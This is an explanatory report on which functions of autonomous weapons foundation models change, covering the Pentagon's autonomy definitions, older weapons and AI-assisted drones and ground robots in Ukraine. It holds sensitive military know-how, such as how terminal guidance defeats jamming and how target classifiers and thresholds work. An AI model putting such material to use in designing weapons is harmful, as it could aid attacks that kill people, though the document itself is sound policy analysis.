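# Which parts of autonomous weapons foundation models actually change

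## What are the parts of an autonomous weapon, and what could they do before foundation models?

An autonomous weapon is one that can choose and attack a target without further human input once a person has activated it. Such weapons include ship guns, missiles, drones and ground robots, and some are decades old. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on the subject, said in the podcast episode *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 armed forces have fielded such systems since the early 1980s. Many run on fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance.

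Foundation models are a newer kind of software, large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots, and robotics laboratories now connect such models to cameras and motors. A weapon that finds, selects and strikes a target does several separate jobs, and a model that excels at one may add nothing to the next, so whether foundation models change autonomous weapons depends on the job. This section separates those jobs and describes how well older weapons already did each one.

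### Five functions, from an order to a movement

Suppose a harbour rescue service has two quadrotors, which are small drones with four rotors each. An orange rowing boat has come loose in the night, and the duty officer orders the drones to search the water off the north jetty, stay clear of the swimming beach, and hover over the boat until a motorboat arrives. Turning that order into rotor movement takes five functions.

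The *command interface* turns a person's order into instructions that machines can execute. With conventional software, the officer enters the order by drawing a box on a map, marking the beach as closed airspace and picking "small boat" from a menu, not by typing a sentence. The software stores these inputs as coordinates, a forbidden zone and an object class.

*Planning* turns a goal into an ordered set of tasks and assigns them to vehicles or units. For example, one drone is assigned the eastern half of the box and the other the western half. Each must take off, sweep its half in strips, hover if it finds the boat, and return if its battery runs low.

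*Perception* means finding and following objects in sensor data, and working out where the vehicle itself is. A detector outlines the boats in each camera frame, a tracker follows each boat from one frame to the next, and another process estimates the drone's position.

*Target identification* is a different task from detection. Suppose the eastern drone finds two orange rowing boats, one drifting empty and one with a man in it, fishing. The detector correctly labels both as small boats, but telling which one the officer meant requires knowledge of the order and its purpose. In a weapon, identification is more demanding because it means deciding whether the order and the law allow a force to attack a detected object. A tank's fairly distinctive shape helps a detector recognize it, but identification can also require knowing whether its crew has surrendered or who is sheltering beside it.

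*Actuation* turns a planned movement into motor, rudder or wheel commands. For the drone, that means setting a path across the water, then continually making small changes in rotor speed to follow it and hold a hover in the wind.

These functions run at very different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a quadrotor. Object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second. A three-dimensional map of the surroundings refreshes about twice a second, and a trajectory planner, which works out a path around obstacles, runs about ten times a second. The flight controller runs around 200 times a second, using motion sensors that may report 1,000 times a second. A large model that needs a full second to answer could still split a search area between two drones, but it would be too slow to do the flight controller's job, which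 takes some 200 cycles in that time.

The textbook divides a robot's work into three stages: See, Think and Act. These are enough to describe a delivery robot, but for a weapon they obscure two things people argue about, so how the weapon receives its orders and who or what judges the target each need a separate function. The five-part scheme groups the trajectory planner with actuation because the planner starts from a task that another component has already chosen.

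Some newer robots don't have these separate components. A single network turns camera images into movements, and no identifiable part of it does the planning. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the underlying roles remain, because a robot must still perceive, decide and move to work. One can therefore still ask which of the five functions a single network performs, and how well.

### Foundation models, VLMs and VLAs

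The term *foundation model* describes how people train and use a model, whatever its internal design. Under the definition that Gammelli and colleagues adopt, a foundation model is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and developers can adapt it to a wide range of tasks. Because it already has general knowledge of objects and the physical world, a robot builder needs fewer examples of the particular job. It can often take text, images and sound together, and people can give it goals in ordinary language. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on 438 articles, finds that robots use language models mainly as planners and translators. In SayCan, a system from 2023, a language model proposes the next steps and a second component filters out those that the robot cannot carry out. The review also lists the weaknesses of language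 models: they have no direct contact with the physical world, they generate false information, they respond slowly, and their output changes with the wording of the input.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. The duty officer could send one a frame from the eastern drone and ask whether anyone is sitting in the boat, even though nobody had trained a detector for occupied boats. Psiris and colleagues use the term somewhat more broadly, to include CLIP (2021), which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that software can compare, and OWL-ViT (2022), which draws a box around whatever a text prompt names. OWL-ViT is an open-vocabulary detector. Older, closed-set detectors recognise only the object classes in their training data. A VLM cannot specify precise movements, so a robot that uses one still needs separate software to control its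 motion.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movement commands for a robot. It performs something like the whole chain in one network. RT-1, an early example that Psiris and colleagues describe, learned from more than 130,000 recorded runs on real robots to drive about and handle objects. Its successor, RT-2, was also trained on web images and text, and could cope with objects and tasks absent from the robot data. VLAs need many recordings of robots at work, which are expensive to make, and they respond slowly.

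Across all these types, Psiris and colleagues observe a trade-off between breadth of understanding and fast physical execution, which they see as a reason to combine several models in one robot. Together with the quadrotor's update rates, this trade-off suggests that the broadest models should matter most to a weapon's command interface and planning, where an answer can wait a second or more, and least to its motor control. This is only a first expectation, and target identification fits it badly because it needs broad understanding, often quickly.

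### Who selects the target

Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The US military follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which sets out three categories.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. One subclass, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, is designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service also describes the human as out of the loop in the first kind of system, on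 the loop in the second and in the loop in the third.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends almost entirely on what "select" means and how narrow a "specific target group" has to be. The directive's examples of such a group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A type of target does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. A drone with a camera and tank-recognition software is therefore semi-autonomous when an officer picks out a column of tanks on reconnaissance pictures and sends the drone against that column. The same drone, running the same software, is autonomous when the officer sends it into a valley to attack any tank of a given model.

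Software can handle most of perception and actuation in a weapon that still counts as semi-autonomous. Under the directive, such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and steer itself to the target. The Department of Defense also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to something only after launch, when nobody is watching. They qualify only if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, the missile's own sensor, will find only the chosen targets in its view.

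So we can infer very little about a weapon's technology from whether it is classed as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions depend more on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets than on technical sophistication. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, cites a defence official who said that not every autonomous weapon will use AI. Conversely, a drone with the most advanced model in the world could still be semi-autonomous if a person picks each target.

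The line blurs in practice. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a hard case. A brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, software would decide which vehicles were part of the group a person selected. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may do this.

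The way a weapon is used can also place it in a less autonomous category. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene while the drone carries out a mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator must approve each attack. The drone would then be operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, by design and by operating procedure, even though it has the technical means to be autonomous.

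CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper published after the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, calls the definition functional, not physical, and concludes that it should also apply to command software that picks targets and sends other weapons after them. On that reading, the selecting could happen in the planning function, at a headquarters, with no sophisticated software on the drone. The argument is sound as far as the wording goes, because a definition based on selecting targets should apply no matter which computer selects them.

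### What older weapons could do

Five kinds of weapon show what was possible without foundation models. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles. Anti-radar missiles home in on the emissions of an enemy radar, as does the Harpy, a one-way Israeli drone from the early 1990s. Cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk navigate or find their target by matching sensor data against stored images. The most recent kind is the loitering munition with an image classifier. A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds or is given a target, and an image classifier is software trained to sort pictures into classes.

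| Weapon | What it senses | What its software decides | What a person decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun | Fast incoming objects, by radar | Which of them to shoot at, and when | Whether to switch on automatic mode |
| Anti-radar missile | Radar emissions | Where the emitter is and how to reach it | Which radar to attack |
| Harpy | Radar emissions | Which emitter to attack | Where and when to send it |
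| Image-matching cruise missile | The ground below, or the target ahead | Whether the view matches the stored image, and whether to abort | The target, often down to the exact point of impact |
| Loitering munition with classifier | Camera images | Whether an object belongs to a trained class, and so whether to attack it | The class of target, the search area and how sure the software must be |

Weapons could detect targets early on when those targets stood out from their surroundings. Little else near a ship moves like an incoming missile, and a working radar broadcasts its own position. Horowitz described the Phalanx to Schneider as a gun whose operator can switch on an algorithm when too many missiles are coming in, and the gun then targets and hits them automatically. The Phalanx uses no machine learning, but it is autonomous under the directive's definition, and operator-supervised as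 long as the crew can stop it.

Images are harder to interpret, and the first solution avoided most of the difficulty by matching them to stored pictures. According to The War Zone, a defence news site, the Tomahawk's Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator scans the terrain below and compares the result with pictures loaded before launch, both to correct the missile's course and to find the target. Later missiles such as the Storm Shadow and the American JASSM carry infrared seekers that match a stored image of the target and can steer for a chosen point on it. They also cope with unforeseen conditions that would have caused an older missile to abort or miss. This is automatic target recognition, the general name for software that classifies objects in sensor data as types of military target. But because these missiles rely on a stored image, they can recognise a particular building but not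 buildings in general.

Some anti-ship missiles carry a library of several target types and can choose among the ships they find, according to priorities that people set before launch. Other weapons use a trained classifier. Engineers show it many examples of, say, one army's tanks, and it learns to recognise such tanks in views that were not among the examples. Horowitz described the resulting weapon as a loop in which the munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker, and tests one image after another until it finds a match and attacks. The weapon is autonomous under the directive because "this model of tank" is a type and not a specific target group. It is also a closed-set detector, so it either ignores an object outside its training classes or, worse, mistakes it for the most similar class it knows.

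Before foundation models, these weapons could do much less to identify targets than their hardware suggests. Each relies on a measurable sign in place of a judgement. Depending on the weapon, a radar emission is treated as an enemy radar, a fast approach as an attack, or a good match as the right building. The sign may be present even when a person would judge differently. Horowitz gave the example of a missile finding a radar on the roof of a school or hospital. Such weapons remained acceptable because of the work people did before launch. A pilot had grounds to think that a legitimate target was there. For cruise missiles, planners studied one target in one place at length, which is why, according to The War Zone, these missiles escaped most of the moral argument about autonomy.

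An anti-radar missile and the Harpy use hardware that does much the same job. Each senses radar emissions and flies to the source without needing a human after launch. The missile is semi-autonomous because a pilot chose a particular radar. The Harpy is arguably autonomous, as Just Security puts it, because it searches for an emitter that nobody has picked, and its attack therefore rests on much weaker human judgement.

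With a trained classifier, people also have to set a threshold in advance. The software scores how well an object matches a target, and the threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. The War Zone gives a hypothetical example of two users of an identical drone. One, in a desperate war, sets the threshold low to get as many attacks as possible, while the other sets it high out of concern for civilians. Both will make mistakes. The threshold reflects which errors the user is willing to risk, but it does not enable the classifier to recognize surrender, hospitals or anything else it was not trained to detect.

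Outsiders may be unable to tell afterwards how much a weapon did without human control. A 2021 United Nations report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, apparently with no data link to an operator. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous. According to Just Security, its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

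The command interfaces of the older weapons were crude but worked well. A sailor threw a switch, a pilot pressed a launch button, and a planner loaded a file of coordinates and images. These weapons couldn't take orders in words and didn't need to, because trained staff translated the orders for them. That translation was slow and took skill, but it left little doubt about what the machine had been told. Some of that clarity may be lost when a sentence replaces the file.

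People did almost all the planning. Each weapon had one task, and human planners decided which weapon went where and in what order. Groups of vehicles are the exception. Anduril says the Lattice software it sells coordinates teams of drones under a single operator, and that the drones can divide up the searching and striking. None of this depends on a language model. Conventional software can assign tasks to vehicles once somebody has stated the goal in a form it accepts.

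Actuation was the strongest part of autonomous weapons before foundation models. Cruise missiles have flown themselves for decades. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a cheap long-range attack drone, flies to fixed coordinates without a pilot and cannot search for a target. The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, steers itself into a target after a human has designated it, even if the radio link fails close to the ground. This ability, called terminal guidance, combines ordinary flight control with enough perception to track one object. A foundation model that only flew a drone from one place to another would use far more computing to do what an autopilot already does.

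### When does a foundation model change a function?

A foundation model counts as changing any of the five functions if it does something the baseline could not, or does the same thing at a cost, speed or breadth that alters how armed forces use that function.

The test has its second half because a lower price can completely change how armies use an old function. Image-matching missiles cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars each, so forces keep them for a few carefully studied targets. The War Zone argues that an army could send large numbers of cheap drones that pick their own targets to hunt for moving vehicles far behind the front.

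The software The War Zone describes is image recognition trained on prescribed targets, and Horowitz's tank-seeking munition uses a classifier trained on a narrow set of data. Neither needs a foundation model. If cheap drones begin to choose targets by such means, the change will have come from other kinds of AI. The fair comparison for a foundation model is always the best older method, which may be a small trained detector, rather than a drone with no onboard software.

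The same test applies to breadth. If a closed-set detector knows 20 classes of vehicle and the enemy uses another kind, engineers have to collect new pictures and retrain it. A model that looks for whatever a soldier describes would remove that delay, and would pass the test if it were accurate enough to rely on. A faster language model changes how the system is used if it drafts a plan in minutes that took a staff a day, but not if it takes just as long to produce the same plan in better prose.

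It also matters which function a change is attributed to. Suppose a soldier types "go round the wood and watch the bridge", a language model turns the sentence into map points, and an ordinary autopilot flies to them. On film, the language model would seem to be flying the drone. It may have changed the command interface, and perhaps planning, but it has not changed actuation.

Evidence for any such change comes in four grades, and claims about military AI often slide from one to another without notice.

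*Simulation* is the weakest evidence. It shows that the model worked in a world that programmers built, with the sensor noise and surprises they thought to include. Gammelli and colleagues warn that when any robot learns from recorded examples, small errors add up and carry it into situations the examples did not cover, where it makes larger errors. They also warn that data-driven models in general extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. On a battlefield, an opponent is trying to create such situations. Simulation can still rule methods out, since one that fails there is unlikely to do better in real conditions.

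A *demonstration* solves part of the problem by running the software on real hardware outdoors. The organisers still choose the place, the weather and the target, and they decide which runs to show. Many are also selling something. Just Security warns that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, which is one reason to ask which of the five functions the software performed instead of relying on words such as "autonomous" and "swarm".

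*Procurement* means that an armed force has committed money. This is good evidence that someone with more information than the public expects a benefit, but poor evidence that the benefit exists, because forces also buy things to find out whether they work. Directive 3000.09 defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use, which is separate from testing, exercises and experiments. A contract for a prototype is therefore not fielding. Before fielding a weapon, the Department of Defense asks for testing that gives confidence that it works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

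*Combat use* is the strongest grade, because the enemy is real and the soldiers have alternatives. It shows whether people use a weapon and, over time, whether they keep using it, but it shows much less about what the software did. Wreckage and video show what a drone hit but seldom who or what chose the target. Most accounts come from manufacturers, armies and intelligence services, which all have reasons to make a system sound more or less capable than it is. In the Kargu-2 case, neither side denies that the drone was in Libya, but they disagree about who selected the targets, which is the one fact that would decide the drone's category.

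## What does AI do on drones and ground robots in Ukraine?

Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to a human operator. Where AI runs on the vehicle itself, its main use is a small trained vision model that follows a target a pilot has picked and steers the drone into it when the pilot no longer can.

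### Why jamming pushes control onto the drone

An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that its pilot flies using a live video feed, often straight into a target. Jamming breaks the radio link that carries the video and the pilot's commands by transmitting strong noise on the same frequencies. It can block satellite navigation in the same way.

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes two Russian approaches to jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or gun within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, while larger installations with their own generators disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also bring down Ukrainian drones.

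A pilot may have a clear picture for several kilometres, then lose it to a portable jammer over the last 300 metres, when it is needed most. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in 15 seconds. A hill or building can also block the signal as the drone descends. Even with a working link, the pilot may be reacting to old video. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds between drone and pilot, and in that time a lorry moving at 64 km/h travels some 36 to 53 metres, so the pilot is steering towards where the lorry was.

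All of these problems come from the radio link. A computer on the drone gets the camera picture almost at once and can act on it without radio. Over the last few hundred metres, it only has to track one object for a few seconds. For these reasons, the final approach is the easiest part of an attack to automate.

Links can also fail because of decisions made far from the battlefield. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in November that new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service from the American company SpaceX, were disrupting Ukrainian crews who intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

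Developers on both sides saw the problem early. Axe, a defence journalist, dates Ukrainian work on the idea to mid-2023, by which time the company Twist Robotics had tested software that guided a drone after the pilot locked on to a target. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with similar abilities in March 2024.

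### How terminal guidance works

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS what a pilot sees during an attack with its guidance module. The pilot flies the drone by hand until a moving lorry appears on the screen, then flips a switch. A red square closes around the lorry and the software takes over. One algorithm follows the lorry from frame to frame, a second flies the drone, and a neural network redraws the lorry's outline as its apparent size and shape change.

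In principle, the software repeatedly finds the target in the newest picture, compares its position with the direction of flight, and corrects the course. This continues even if the link to the pilot breaks. Some systems also let the pilot make small corrections on the way in while the link holds.

The pilot selects the patch of the picture that the software should follow, so the software doesn't have to recognise what is in it, such as a lorry. The machine handles perception and actuation for the last stretch, but the pilot identifies the target. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the individual target.

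Accuracy is modest. Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily at a point where the hit would destroy it. CSIS says that VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h but likewise won't necessarily hit a weak part of the armour.

The American Switchblade could already finish an attack after losing its link, but this kind of terminal guidance has since become cheaper. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module, a camera and a small computer with software, at around $50 to $100, and it fits the common types of FPV drone. At that price, an army can put terminal guidance on a weapon it expects to lose on every flight.

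### Small models trained for one job

Some Ukrainian systems also use automatic target recognition, which runs on a very cheap computer and finds a target for the pilot to approve. CSIS reports that the recognition range of such software grew from about 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions.

One example is ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap. Its model, which the manufacturer trained on open-source data, can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. That makes it a closed-set detector with a short list of classes. Detecting civilian cars is useful only if a person or another system decides what to do about them. The model also gives a minivan the same label whether it carries a family or an assault team.

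CSIS describes convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, as the core of many such systems, along with networks that process sequences of frames. Engineers start with publicly available vision software and train it on pictures of the war, an approach summarized in the title of Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). A publicly available vision model differs from a foundation model because, although it may have had general training on everyday photographs, by the time it flies it detects a fixed list of things.

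Ukrainian developers prefer small models partly because the drones can carry only small, cheap chips, and partly because specialised small models can be more accurate. The Avengers team, which analyses drone footage for Ukraine's Ministry of Defence on far larger computers, found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. The team filters its large stock of labelled images to suit a particular camera, altitude or resolution. It keeps a separate set for testing, in which a Russian tank may appear in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or beneath an anti-drone net.

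That result is evidence against the idea that bigger models would take over as soon as chips could run them. But it comes from 2022 to early 2025, when comprehensive models were weaker than they are today.

The small models' weakness is that engineers must keep retraining them on new footage, because both armies use inflatable tanks, dummy guns and new camouflage. Retraining can be slow. For example, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening stations, needs about a week to record enough sound from a new type of drone to train its software. This need for retraining is where an open-vocabulary detector would have the clearest opportunity to improve on the small models.

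### How much does it help?

The best-known figure comes from interviews by CSIS, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these numbers.

The figures rest on agreement among interviewees, some of whom sell the product, rather than on a measured trial. CSIS gives no count of flights, and nothing shows that drones with and without the software flew against similar targets, in similar jamming, with similar pilots. CSIS also describes the change as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a rise to 70 per cent only if the starting point was near 20 per cent. A rise from 10 per cent would be sevenfold.

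A related claim, that one or two drones can now do what took eight or nine, is consistent with the percentages. If each drone independently has a chance *p* of success, an army needs 1/*p* drones on average for one success, which is a little over eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although both claims probably come from the same conversations.

The number of drones that terminal guidance saves depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS also reports that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A skilled pilot therefore needs two or three drones per success without any AI. Terminal guidance would save such a pilot perhaps one drone per target, and would save a novice six or seven. Much of the software's benefit therefore comes from making up for a lack of skill. It also reduces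 training time. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in anything from half an hour to a day, while manual flying takes many hours of practice.

The guidance module would save money even if it improved the success rate by only about half as much as claimed. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100. If guided drones succeeded 40 per cent of the time instead of 75, each success would take an average of two and a half drones and cost $1,500, compared with $4,000 for the eight drones needed without the module.

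It is much less clear how widely armies use the software. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. For 2026, Kryzhanivska reports an allocation of around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones, with no breakdown by type of guidance. Axe (2026), in the newsletter *Trench Art*, writes that "middle-strike" drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring, up to some 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine builds tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, so even if all of them had the software, they would make up only about one per cent of the 9 million. How many of the millions of FPV drones have it is unknown, so these figures can't support an estimate of the share of drones or strikes that use it in late 2026.

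### Fibre-optic cable, the rival answer

An army can also defeat jamming by using fibre-optic drones instead of radio-controlled ones. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies, and the video and commands travel through the cable, where a jammer can't interfere with them. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill where a radio signal would fade.

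The cable also has drawbacks. Its spool adds weight that could have gone to batteries or payload, the drone can go no further than the cable reaches, and the cable can snag or break. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* points out that an autonomous drone could ignore jamming without a cable.

For a single attack on a vehicle a few kilometres away, controlling the drone by cable is the more cautious choice, because a person can still call off the attack in the last second if the lorry turns out to be an ambulance. Nobody can do that once a drone on terminal guidance has lost its link. But cable doesn't help an unskilled pilot, and it occupies one pilot per drone until the attack ends. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical FPV strike, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. An army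 short of soldiers would like to reduce that number, which a better cable can't do.

Jamming alone is a weaker reason for autonomy than it may seem, because control by cable would solve much of the problem. The stronger reasons for on-board software are distance, the shortage of trained pilots and the wish to have one person supervise several drones.

### Long-range drones and Operation Spiderweb

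Cable is no use over long distances, so software does more of the flying. Ukraine's long-range attack drones follow routes that planners have prepared in detail. CSIS describes flight paths of more than 1,000 points and an on-board computer that compares the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data to keep the drone on course without satellite navigation. The Tomahawk missile's image matching works on the same principle, but the drones are far cheaper.

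The Lyutyi drone, which is reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route autonomously. Its final approach was still mainly manual when CSIS described it. People plan the flight and identify the target before launch. One operator receives a 15- to 20-page plan before each mission that sets out the target and the flight minute by minute.

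In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones into Russia on lorries, parked the lorries near air bases thousands of kilometres from the front, and launched the drones at bombers on the ground. President Zelensky said 117 drones were used, each with its own pilot. According to the SBU, the pilots steered the drones over a remote link, and when some lost the signal, AI software kept them flying along a planned route to a target chosen in advance.

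The SBU said the Spiderweb attack hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Neither figure separates out the hits that software completed without a pilot. The SBU described AI as a backup for people who had spent a year and a half planning the attack and had chosen the targets themselves. Spiderweb is therefore another case of AI guiding drones after they lose their link to the pilot. The parked bombers were also among the easiest targets for a trained vision model because they were large, distinctive, motionless and in known places.

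### Has anyone fielded a fully autonomous drone?

Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already used in combat, and a 2026 CSIS analysis contradicts itself on this point. It says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the vehicle itself, and that Russia has come closest with a "fully autonomous" drone called the V2U. Later it urges the United States to start experimenting now, arguing that Russia already uses fully autonomous weapons in combat and gains experience each time.

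In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency publicly described the V2U, a Russian attack drone, after examining wreckage. The agency said the drone can search for and select targets by itself, and believed it navigates largely by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the ground.

Most of the contradiction comes from using two different standards. CSIS counts a drone as truly autonomous if a commander gives it a goal and it works out the route, the navigation, the target and the way to strike it. Under the Pentagon's directive, all that matters is whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A drone that flies to a district on a fixed route, looks for anything its detector classifies as a fuel tanker and dives on it is autonomous under the directive but not by CSIS's standard. On that reading, Russia may well have fielded autonomous weapons without anyone having fielded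 end-to-end autonomy. Loose language adds to the confusion, since Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and people there often say "autonomous" when they mean "unmanned", as CSIS noted in 2025.

The remaining dispute is over whether Russia lets AI choose the final target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, describes an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall instead, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who studied the wreckage from this and several other attacks believe they can prove that AI chose the final target.

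Kryzhanivska reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She writes that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts she cites think Russia is using its recent daytime raids, which are less efficient than night attacks, to train and calibrate such systems.

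These reports are more specific than anything available in 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets and still relied on human intelligence. But they come largely from one side. A computer recovered from a wreck may contain software that can choose a target, but a pilot may still have marked the petrol station beforehand. On balance, the evidence suggests that Russia has used drones that select their own targets, at least experimentally, though it is unknown how often it has used them or how reliably they work.

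There is less evidence for the Ukrainian case. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of the account in *Line Crossed* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed and places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

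InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, that fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in a test. He said the quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to an AI "Terminator" mode. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers. Nobody had watched them die, but the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That inference is weak, because the battlefield was full of other weapons. A Ukrainian commander in the same account said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

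If the story is true, it is a smaller technical milestone than the headlines suggested. Drones ordered to attack anything in an area don't need to identify targets. They only have to detect something and hit it, which small detectors already made possible in 2024. Whoever drew the boundary of the area had the harder task of telling soldiers from civilians and Russians from Ukrainians. Small Wars Journal calls the test, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people, but the United Nations report on the Kargu-2 in Libya made a similar claim five years earlier.

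### Ground robots: many missions, mostly by remote control

Ukraine's ground robots are small wheeled or tracked vehicles, and AI has little to do with their rise. Russian FPV drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to bring up supplies or collect the wounded. Robots took over that work during 2025 and 2026, and almost every Ukrainian brigade came to have a company or battalion of them (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*).

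The Ministry of Defence publishes monthly counts, which 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) lists for the year to October.

| Month of 2026 | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

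October's 31,398 missions averaged about a thousand a day, and the ten-month total was just over 171,000. Farrell says the vast majority are simple supply runs. Robots also evacuate casualties, scout, lay and clear mines, launch drones and attack. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) describes all the October missions as supply and evacuation, so the count may exclude assaults.

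The ministry's count comes from units that log each successful mission to earn points, which they can spend on drones and other equipment in an official online market. This gives them a good reason to record every run, so part of the growth could reflect better record-keeping. The total excludes failed runs, so it doesn't show how many robots were lost on the way. Counts of Russian losses need the same caution. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally for the whole war since 2022 is lower, at 3,213. The two counts must use different rules, since losses in one year can't exceed losses for the whole war.

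Armed robots attract more attention than robots that carry supplies. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people operated all of them by remote control. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes another robot that held a position for 45 days, also under remote control.

In the largest reported ground robot assault, in the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, which relies on Russian accounts, lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among their loads. Russian drones stopped the attack, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe expects Ukraine to try again because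 it is building such robots by the tens of thousands.

Even in an assault without soldiers on the ground, each robot may still be driven remotely by a person in a shelter. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun working on autonomous navigation for ground vehicles. Driving is harder to automate than flying because a ground robot has to get past ditches, mud, wreckage and branches, while a drone above the trees has little to run into. A ground robot also has a worse radio link because it sits low, where rises in the ground can block the signal.

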